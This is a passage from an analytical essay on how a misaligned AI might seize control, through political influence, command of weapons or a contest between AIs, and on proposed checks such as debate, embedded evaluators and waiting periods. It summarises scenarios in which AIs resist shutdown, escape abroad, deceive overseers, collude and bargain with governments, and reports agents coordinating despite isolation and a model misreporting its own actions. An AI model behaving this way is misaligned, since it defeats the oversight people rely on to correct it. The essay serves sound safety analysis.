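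Steckler's cavalry example partly supports Scharre. Most of the 30-year delay fell between the world wars, when no enemy was forcing the Army to change. The armed forces have also adopted some AI quickly, such as the Maven targeting system, which commanders could use without first replacing tanks or aircraft.

Maven also points to a gap in Steckler's argument. He counts the equipment that an AI could not operate, but the people who do operate it act on information. If an AI chose the targets and summarised the intelligence, it could misdirect an arsenal that was offline. The report that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo nearly did this by accident. An AI that deliberately misled commanders could start a war or leave an army in the wrong place. It would still have much less control than if it commanded the army, because soldiers would notice when their orders stopped making sense.

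Factories are the other bottleneck. Daniel Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, agrees that once AI can do all intellectual work, the main limit on its power will be physical, but he told Rodriguez that he expects the economy to transform rapidly and overcome that limit. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, his group, the AI Futures Project, also rejects the view that safety concerns will make advanced AI take decades to spread. The Pentagon's eagerness to put chatbots on its networks fits that argument. But installing a chatbot takes minutes, while building a robot factory requires someone to find land, machines and raw materials, even with an excellent design.

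Steckler seems right about the armed forces of 2026, and probably about those of the next few years. His argument weakens the longer a capability explosion continues and people keep buying what it produces. He also points out that poorly controlled military AI could do enormous harm even without a takeover, and that officials who would dismiss a story about robot coups may listen to a warning about that harm. Many precautions against it would also help prevent a takeover.

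Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, likewise take the summer's break-ins seriously without accepting the AI safety community's reading of them. They describe their position as a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. This matters for a faster seizure of control because the break-ins are good evidence that agents can escape restrictions on computers, but much weaker evidence about anything beyond computers.

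### People would have to agree first

In Greenblatt's story, the robots exist because two governments ordered them, and in Cotra's, armed forces depend on AI because they chose to. Without decisions like these, a misaligned AI could do a lot of damage through computers, but people with physical access to the datacentre could still turn it off. So the fast case begins with much of the political route.

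The AI might not have to persuade anyone during that stage. A general who feared losing to China could hand over a weapons system without asking an AI, and a company could automate its research because a rival had. Influence would help the AI most when people hesitated. The AI might then exaggerate the enemy's progress, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*, or describe a human check as a delay that would get people killed.

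Scharre's example of such a check is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computer reported in 1983 that five American missiles were on their way. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and correctly judged the warning false. Anyone arguing for speed would count the minutes he spent thinking as a weakness. An army that accepted this argument would lose people like him, who are best placed to refuse a bad order from an AI.

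A fast seizure of control could require less agreement from people if one company were far ahead of the others. Cotra thinks that a company with exclusive use of a vast superintelligent workforce might quickly develop weapons that threatened even the US military. It could do this without selling its best AI to anybody, so the government would not have agreed to depend on it. Some people would still have to build and supply the factories, and others would have to leave the company alone while they did. An AI might also get concessions by threatening people who had never relied on it, but it would first have to obtain the means to cause enough harm.

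### A contest between AIs

Agent-4 accepts its own shutdown in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo now considers this a flaw because such an AI would probably find some way to resist. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted. The scenario also gives OpenBrain close competitors and makes AI persuasion more important than in *AI 2027*.

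Companies competing for customers release powerful AI early. One company's model makes a careless change to hospital software, and four patients die. The deaths alarm a public already angry about lost jobs, so Americans are readier to act when the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October 2027. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a rival company's AI, to test each other. Elara-3 is honest and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-4 responds by pointing to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour, and the human scientists can't be sure which to believe.

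The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, since the evidence suggests it is more likely misaligned than not. But copies survive abroad, and Agent-4 has already found an ally in Deep-2, a misaligned AI with great influence over China's government.

Agent-4 now needs hosts, so it writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It admits that they have reason to distrust it, but says they have more reason to distrust the United States, which will soon leave them behind. It also promises that they can watch everything it does and switch it off at any time.

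The United States responds by threatening trade restrictions and offering to share 15% of its AI computing power and access to Elara-3. Its closest allies also get a limited vote on the most important decisions about AI. Many countries accept. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin to use Agent-4 for unimportant tasks. As tension rises, they give it more important ones, and several put it in charge of choosing military targets.

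Even with all of this, the two misaligned AIs estimate only a 10% chance of taking over, and much of that depends on getting people to fight one another. Waiting would make their position worse, because America has far more computing power and Elara-3 will soon be much more capable than either of them. After Iran attacks a datacentre, the United States follows Elara-3's advice and responds with restraint, and the world war the AIs needed doesn't happen.

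Deep-2 and Agent-4 instead offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe, half for Deep-2 and a quarter for Agent-4. Elara-3 tells the White House, which accepts. Other governments learn only about the public part of the agreement, an arms-control treaty that at first requires them to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

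The weaker side gets the larger share because it minds a war less. If the two AIs cared only about their expected share, and fighting gave them a 10% chance of everything, they would do better to accept any offer above 10%. Elara-3 and the Americans would probably win a war, but they would accept much less than 90% to avoid the deaths and the risk of losing everything. An AI too weak to seize control could still gain a lot from being able to threaten to try.

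Kokotajlo finds the events a bit too fast and optimistic, though he says that similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. He can also imagine America racing ahead and winning, or an actual world war. The scenario's main author thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed. One reader doubted that voters would react so strongly to four deaths in a hospital, and expected the story to disappear from the news within a day or so. If so, the government would have had much less public support for shutting Agent-4 down.

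In this scenario, the escaped AI has few computers and no army. It spends most of its time writing to presidents and gets its weapons largely from governments that want its help, even though it looks like the best candidate for a quick seizure of control.

### The routes side by side

No country has lost control by any of these routes, so a comparison has to rely on the scenarios and the objections to them.

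| | Political route | Influence serving one person | Rapid seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities needed | Advice and lobbying of at least professional quality, in many offices at once | The same, plus a secret loyalty that survives testing, or open command of AI workers | Command of weapons, factories or other key systems; ordinary persuasion may be enough |
| Time | Months in *AI 2027*; probably years if institutions change without a scheming AI | Hours for a coup; more than a year for a quiet rise | Hours to weeks, after months or years of growing dependence |
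| Human cooperation | Wide and continuing | One ambitious leader, a few allies and many people who trust the AI | Wide beforehand, very little during the seizure |
| Visibility | People see the advice but may miss the pattern | People see the leader's rise but not the AI's part in it | People can see the dependence grow; the seizure itself is obvious |
| Reversibility | Good at first, worse as people lose skills and alternatives | Fair while courts, elections and rivals still work | Good before the seizure, very poor after it |
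| Likeliest point of failure | Officials keep other advisers, or refuse to extend the AI's authority | An insider talks, or the government steps in | Armed forces keep people and equipment that the AI cannot command |

A rapid seizure has one clear advantage for a misaligned AI, because people couldn't take back control if they later changed their minds. An AI that relies on political influence has to keep many people content for a long time, and any election or scandal could bring in somebody who wants to restrict it. But an AI that was already getting what it wanted through advice, like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, would have little reason to risk a fight. Force would become more attractive if people started to take their power back.

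A takeover by people can also lead to a takeover by AI. In a conversation with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, described a future in which a handful of people in practice control the political decisions that matter. If they had armed an AI to secure their position, it would also have the means to remove them.

A complete seizure by force seems less likely than the dependence that has to come before it, because it also requires a successful attack, but how much less likely is unknown. The estimates described earlier, 2% to 20% for a chief executive becoming dictator and 23% for a very small group taking control, don't cover takeover by a misaligned AI. The 10% in the scenario is what two fictional AIs believe about their own position in one particular week. *Persuasion Undermining Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports a survey of researchers,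 conducted for the research organisation FAR.AI, in which opinions were highly mixed on which persuasion scenarios are riskiest.

### Faster progress and more rivals

A faster explosion would leave the leading AI further ahead of anything that could check it, but it would not speed up retraining soldiers or building factories. Suppose that an army needs five years to hand its main weapons over to AI. If AI progressed ten times faster than it does today over those five years, the AI that received the weapons would be ahead of today's AI by fifty years of progress at today's pace, instead of five. Until the handover, people would still control the weapons while AI overtook them at nearly everything else.

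The political route would probably open first in a very fast explosion, because an executive or a minister can start following an AI's advice the same day. A slower explosion would give armies time to become dependent on AI, but it would also give people time to learn from failures such as the hospital deaths. The greatest risk of a rapid seizure might come from an explosion that began after armed forces had automated, because a much more capable AI could then take over systems that had been safe enough with its predecessors.

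Speed also affects how long an AI can wait before trying to seize control. In the contest between AIs, Agent-4 is about to fall behind Elara-3, so a 10% chance of success today is better for it than a smaller chance next year. An AI in that position might attempt a seizure that would probably fail. People would usually have a better chance of defeating such an early attempt, though it could still do great harm.

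Having several leading AIs would make it more likely that at least one shared its developers' goals, and also that at least one didn't. Suppose each AI has a 50% chance of sharing those goals, independently of the others. With three AIs, the chance that at least one shares them is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the chance that at least one doesn't is also 87.5%. The contest between the AIs would then matter more than any one developer's success. But companies train their models in similar ways, so both chances would in reality be closer to 50%.

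An honest AI would have some advantages in such a contest. According to AI Futures Project, it can prove its case more easily because the facts support it, and people who believe it can give it more computing power. But a misaligned AI can break laws and hurt people, while an honest one would stop to ask permission. The balance would depend partly on whether attack or defence was easier in the areas where they fought. It would also depend on whether people recognised which AI was honest. In the scenario, a dozen governments get this wrong because Agent-4's story suits them.

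Misaligned AIs might also cooperate. Cotra warns that the AIs running the American and Chinese armed forces could work together against both governments, even if they had different goals, because each might gain more that way than by serving its own side. Such an alliance would be unstable, because either AI would gain even more by betraying the other once it could win alone. In the scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 keep cooperating only because neither is ever strong enough to do so.

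Close competition would also leave companies with less time for safety work. But it would make it considerably harder for one company, or its AI, to seize control, as long as the rivals' models were independent. It would do less to prevent AI systems from taking control through political influence, because three competing AI advisers could each gain influence.

### Would superhuman persuasion come before automated research?

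Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted on social media in October 2023 that AI would become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. If he was right, AI could influence the decision to start a capability explosion. If automated research comes first, people will make that decision amid ordinary political arguments, but they may face superhuman persuasion soon afterwards, with little time to prepare.

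AI already out-argues champion debaters in text, but the experiments of 2025 and 2026 show superhuman volume more than superhuman skill. They therefore support Altman's view less than they first appear to, and he was presumably thinking of something broader. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) gives the examples of an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai, China's first premier, at diplomacy. Linch's idea of persuasion also includes changing what people expect others to do, as in the military coup described earlier, but not a robot pointing a gun.

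Linch considers persuasion a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. This fits the scenarios, in which the AI needs people's help most before it controls anything. Linch also thinks that persuasion could be catastrophic without a takeover, for example by leaving people with false beliefs just when they have to make difficult decisions about AI.

In December 2026, however, Linch revised part of this view. Most of the article was written before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research, but doesn't say which is more likely to come first. Linch also leans towards making a pause in AI development a higher priority.

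The revision seems sound. METR's evidence was about research, and it suggests that automated research is closer without showing similar progress in persuasion. Linch also notes that people who persuade for a living have adopted AI about as quickly as other office workers, while software engineers have adopted it much faster. If AI were already as good as professionals at much of the work of sales or diplomacy, adoption in those professions should be closer to that in software engineering.

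80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* includes an argument by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier that even a superhuman AI would not be very persuasive. If he is right, a misaligned AI would have to rely more on being useful, making deals or using force. Greenblatt's robot coup would still be possible, because the two governments want the robots for their own reasons.

Whether dangerous persuasion arrives before a misaligned AI capable of strategy may also matter less than it seems. An earlier essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, focused on that question, and its author later thought it had done so too much. The author suspected a bigger risk was that developers would solve alignment in a narrow sense while people still lacked the wisdom to handle persuasive technology. The owner of an AI that did exactly as asked could then use it to win an argument that should have stayed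 open.

Automated research could shorten the wait for superhuman persuasion, but the AIs doing it would still need people to practise on, and people would not change their minds any faster. For some months an AI might be far better than anyone at research but only about as good at politics as a professional lobbyist. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* faces roughly that kind of AI in October 2027, when two votes decide whether it stays in use.

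## What could keep human judgement independent?

In the *AI 2027* scenario, two members of the Oversight Committee could have stopped Agent-4 by changing their votes. They would have needed evidence that did not come from the AI, institutions that let them act on it, and enough time to think. Most proposals for keeping human judgement independent protect one of these. Researchers have tested only a few, and none against an AI that was better than people at politics.

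### Advisers that can contradict each other

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Officials could then compare the AIs' advice. But rival AIs may have neither the motive nor the opportunity to expose a lie. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* therefore proposes positioning AIs with conflicting goals to catch one another's lies. An AI checking another's advice would need the original documents rather than the other AI's summary, and its report would have to reach officials without passing through that AI.

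If a whole government uses one AI, Rushing advises against giving it a large shared memory. Copies that cannot communicate may contradict one another, which is how researchers catch Agent-4 in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. But an assistant is more useful if it has access to other departments' decisions, so officials will keep asking for shared memory. Separation can also fail. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had set the agents that broke into Hugging Face to work in isolation from one another, but they coordinated anyway.

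Researchers have tested debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than either decides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they could not see. Two language models with access to the text argued for different answers, and software checked that their quotations were real. People who followed the debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that the truth was easier to defend.

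*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared debates between people with consultations, in which a lone adviser argued for the right answer only half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultations. This is encouraging because an official with one AI is in much the same position as the judges who heard a single adviser.

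Other results are weaker. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models as judges on a wider range of tasks. The judges did consistently better with debate than with a single adviser assigned a side at random. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the debaters had no such advantage.

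Debate might help officials, who often lack information that their AIs have, but these experiments used questions with known answers, and one debater always defended the truth. If two misaligned AIs both wanted a project to continue, both might fail to make the best case for stopping it. A minister's decision also depends on values and on predictions that nobody can check in advance. Debate therefore seems most useful for checking particular claims in a briefing, such as whether the AI reported a test result accurately, and much less useful for deciding whether to pause. Rushing hopes that people can design good procedures for settling disagreements between AIs, but isn't sure they will want to use them.

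### Tests of honesty and people who can still check

Publicising outside test results could alert everybody to a dishonest model at once, so nobody would have to convince each official separately. Rushing wants independent researchers to test whether models tell the truth, and to publicise any lies widely enough that governments notice. Somebody who discovered a particular lie could also tell the developer, who might be able to train the model to stop repeating it. That may be easier than persuading officials who already believe the lie. Rushing is more sceptical about training a model to be truthful in general, because a model that is already trying to deceive people might keep doing so.

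Some outside testing already happens. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage in July 2026. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that the usual practice of testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, because a model can do serious harm inside the company long before then, and because much depends on the company's own procedures, which a test of the model cannot measure. Models may also realise that they are being tested, which Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed affects how they behave. A test could therefore catch a careless or sycophantic AI adviser but miss one that behaved well whenever it suspected a test.

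Human experts who stay in practice are another kind of check on AI advice. Skill may be one reason why wrong AI advice misled the West Point cadets less often than the public, since people who can do a task themselves have something to compare the advice with. A ministry could also easily copy that experiment's procedure by asking its specialists to write down their views before anyone opens the AI's briefing. It would take another experiment to find out how much this helps.

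Practice takes time, since specialists would have to keep doing work that an AI could do faster. A government that feared falling behind would be tempted to cut it early. Even well-practised experts could have outdated knowledge during a capability explosion, because what they had learned from one generation of models might not apply to the next. They would probably be most useful on questions that change slowly, such as whether a proposed treaty gives inspectors enough access or whether a constituency really supports a bill.

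### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could give a body like the Oversight Committee information that did not come from the AI. Two companies began to let such evaluators in during late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own. Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

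Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. The assessment of Anthropic's research speed was an early test of these terms. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed some evidence on the grounds that it might help other developers, but METR could describe what kind of evidence it was. Readers must still take METR's judgement on trust, but they know how much they are trusting, which they would not know if Anthropic had edited the report without saying so.

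Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. That would be more control than their public statements suggested. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Some of the fear is reasonable, since an evaluator could take valuable methods to a rival. But outsiders often need to know how a company trains its models to judge whether the models are dangerous.

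OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreement most relevant to persuasion is with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab whose task is to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks from early December to study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

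It is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the complete findings. That restriction would matter a great deal in a capability explosion, when the most capable models might be used only inside the company for months. The committee could learn that such a model was manipulative without legislators or the public finding out.

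Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors during training, testing and internal use. Such behaviour includes much of what Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

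Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four assessor groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read internal messages. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it and the groups are credible, but agrees that it falls short of the pledge.

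The rule about conversations may be the most serious limit. In *AI 2027*, the safety team suspects Agent-4 weeks before the public does, and the public learns of it only because somebody leaks a memo. An evaluator who could talk freely to the safety team might have brought the team's concerns to the committee without a leak. A worried employee is much less likely to approach an evaluator who must tell the company first.

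The companies also choose their evaluators and could switch to more lenient ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to give evaluators access. Accredited auditors or a government body could examine a model before the company used it internally, or work inside the company permanently, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Evaluators would then depend less on the companies' goodwill but more on the government, which could appoint evaluators loyal to it.

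### The model that OpenAI did not release

Test results can stop a release even when a company would rather go ahead. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). OpenAI had been expected to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, the following month. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do and one of whether it reported its own actions properly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

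Both faults would make an AI adviser dangerous, because people can't correct its actions if it misreports them. So the tests measured something that matters for human control. The results reached people with the authority to act, who accepted a commercial cost. This counts against the view that a company in a race will always explain away a warning.

OpenAI's decision was easier than the one in *AI 2027*. OpenAI could keep selling the older model, and the delay was short because it had released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. The committee in the story would have had to give up its best AI researcher while a rival was two months behind. OpenAI was also deciding what to release to customers. In a capability explosion, the more important decision would be whether a company's own staff may use a model that has failed its tests. The tests also worked because the model showed its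 faults during testing, which a more capable model might avoid doing.

### Persuasion in the companies' safety rules

It is less clear whether a company would hold back a model for being too persuasive. The leading companies have safety frameworks, documents that list the abilities they consider most dangerous and what they will do if a model acquires them. The companies have treated persuasion in quite different ways.

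OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead address it through its rules for how models should behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse such as covert influence campaigns. The new framework tracked only risks that met several criteria, including that the harm be severe, measurable, and either sudden or irreversible.

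Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if people could cause severe harm by misusing the model to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations. The company said the addition built on its research into how AI systems manipulate people. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but thought the ability was too poorly understood to make commitments about.

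OpenAI's reasons make sense for election propaganda, where the evidence so far shows little effect and a company can ban the customers responsible. They fit the political route badly, because a ban on lobbying by customers doesn't cover a model that advises the company's own executives, and gradual influence over a few officials would be neither sudden nor easy to measure. OpenAI still tests its models for manipulation, and Transluce is reviewing those tests. But testing whether a model tends to manipulate people is different from setting a threshold for how persuasive it could be. A model that never lies might pass the tests and still sway a minister by leaving out information.

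Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to the problem, but it also focuses on misuse by people, and it will be hard to apply. The obvious test, measuring how much one conversation changes someone's mind, would miss influence that a model gained by giving good advice for months or by brokering deals. Companies would need longer studies in which people relied on a model for real work.

Linch argues that persuasion is among the most important AI abilities to worry about, and complains that many people in AI safety treat it as one item on a long list. The experiments described earlier give some support for setting a threshold for persuasion, though not necessarily for blocking the release of models that are as persuasive as today's. A company could start by committing to extra checks before letting executives or governments depend on a model for advice.

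### Rules and equal access across government

Legislators can't check a company they know little about. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover how AI companies use AI in their own research or don't specify what to measure. They propose standard reports to governments and auditors, which could cover how much of the research AI does, how fast models are improving, how a company decides to use a system more widely, and any incidents. They also propose reporting where companies use AI in high-stakes research decisions, which would give outsiders some of the information they lack about company leaders' reliance on AI. The reports probably still wouldn't cover a chief executive's private requests to AI for political advice.

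Reports help only if somebody competent reads them. If the company's AI wrote the report and the regulator's copy of the same AI summarised it, a person would see very little of the evidence. A small staff that audited a random sample of the original records could make it much riskier for the company to submit a misleading report.

Rules about what each person may ask an AI to do would address the case in which the AI serves one person. Forethought wants AI companies to write and enforce rules against misuse and to audit their systems for secret loyalties. In Kastner's story, the chief executive begins by talking to a private version of the AI that never refuses him. A ban on using such a version alone, and records that the board or an outside auditor could read, would have made that first conversation much riskier for him. These measures would have done little if he had already made the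 systems keeping the records loyal to him.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments publish the instructions that describe how official AI systems should behave, require those systems to follow the law, and buy AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government. If only the executive has a strong model, legislators and judges must evaluate the executive's plans with weaker help or ask the executive's AI to explain them. During a capability explosion, even a few months' delay would create a large gap in ability, so the branches would need to get strong models at nearly the same time to have equal access.

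A court and a president who used the same model could be misled together, so equal access does not guarantee independence. A government could give each branch a model from a different supplier, but one branch might then have a weaker model. Wider access also creates more opportunities for theft and misuse, which is a better reason to withhold a model's hacking or weapons skills than its help with reading a budget. Chan and colleagues would also give citizens and civil society timely access, so that these groups could detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. Nobody has yet shown how well these measures would work against a determined president, who would often control the purchasing.

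### Time to decide

Better information is of little use if people must decide before they can absorb it. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider limits on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads in datacentres. They also want governments to run war games and prepare emergency plans in advance, because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Preparing early would help against persuasion too, because people would choose the rules before an AI existed that could talk them out of those rules.

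Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most specific proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research on the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

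The wait would slow progress less than one might expect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's model of a capability explosion. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are shorter than the year or two Amodei had hoped pacing might gain. They are short because the company keeps working with its current best model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The exact figures depend on a speculative model, but this explanation is convincing.

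Even a short wait could improve a particular decision by letting outsiders examine the new model before it helps build the next one. Evaluators already working inside the company could start before training ended and finish sooner. But 14 days is very little time. The US drug regulator must give 15 days' notice of an advisory meeting. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the first essay's proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

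Rivals are the main practical obstacle to waiting. A company that waited alone would fall behind, which is why Amodei wants a law that binds all American frontier companies, though it would not bind Chinese ones. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain leads by two or three months at the crucial moments, so a four-month delay would put it behind. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

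Eli Lifland shares this worry but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Much depends on whether each side could verify the other's compliance, and Chan and colleagues want governments to develop the tools for that now. If Lifland is right that many years are needed, a 60-day wait is useful mainly as practice for a longer one.

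Others distrust Amodei's motives. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would get rules that suit them. Anthropic has an interest in rules it already follows, and rich companies can more easily afford audits. The charge fits the waiting period less well, because the wait applies to models at the frontier and gives everyone behind them time to catch up. The risk of favouritism is greater if officials can decide case by case who must wait. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

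Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days covers only research aimed at improving future models. Its leaders could still ask the new model for advice during those two weeks, including on whether the model was safe to use, which would give the model a chance to persuade them. A company could close this gap by also waiting before it asks the model any question about the model's own future.
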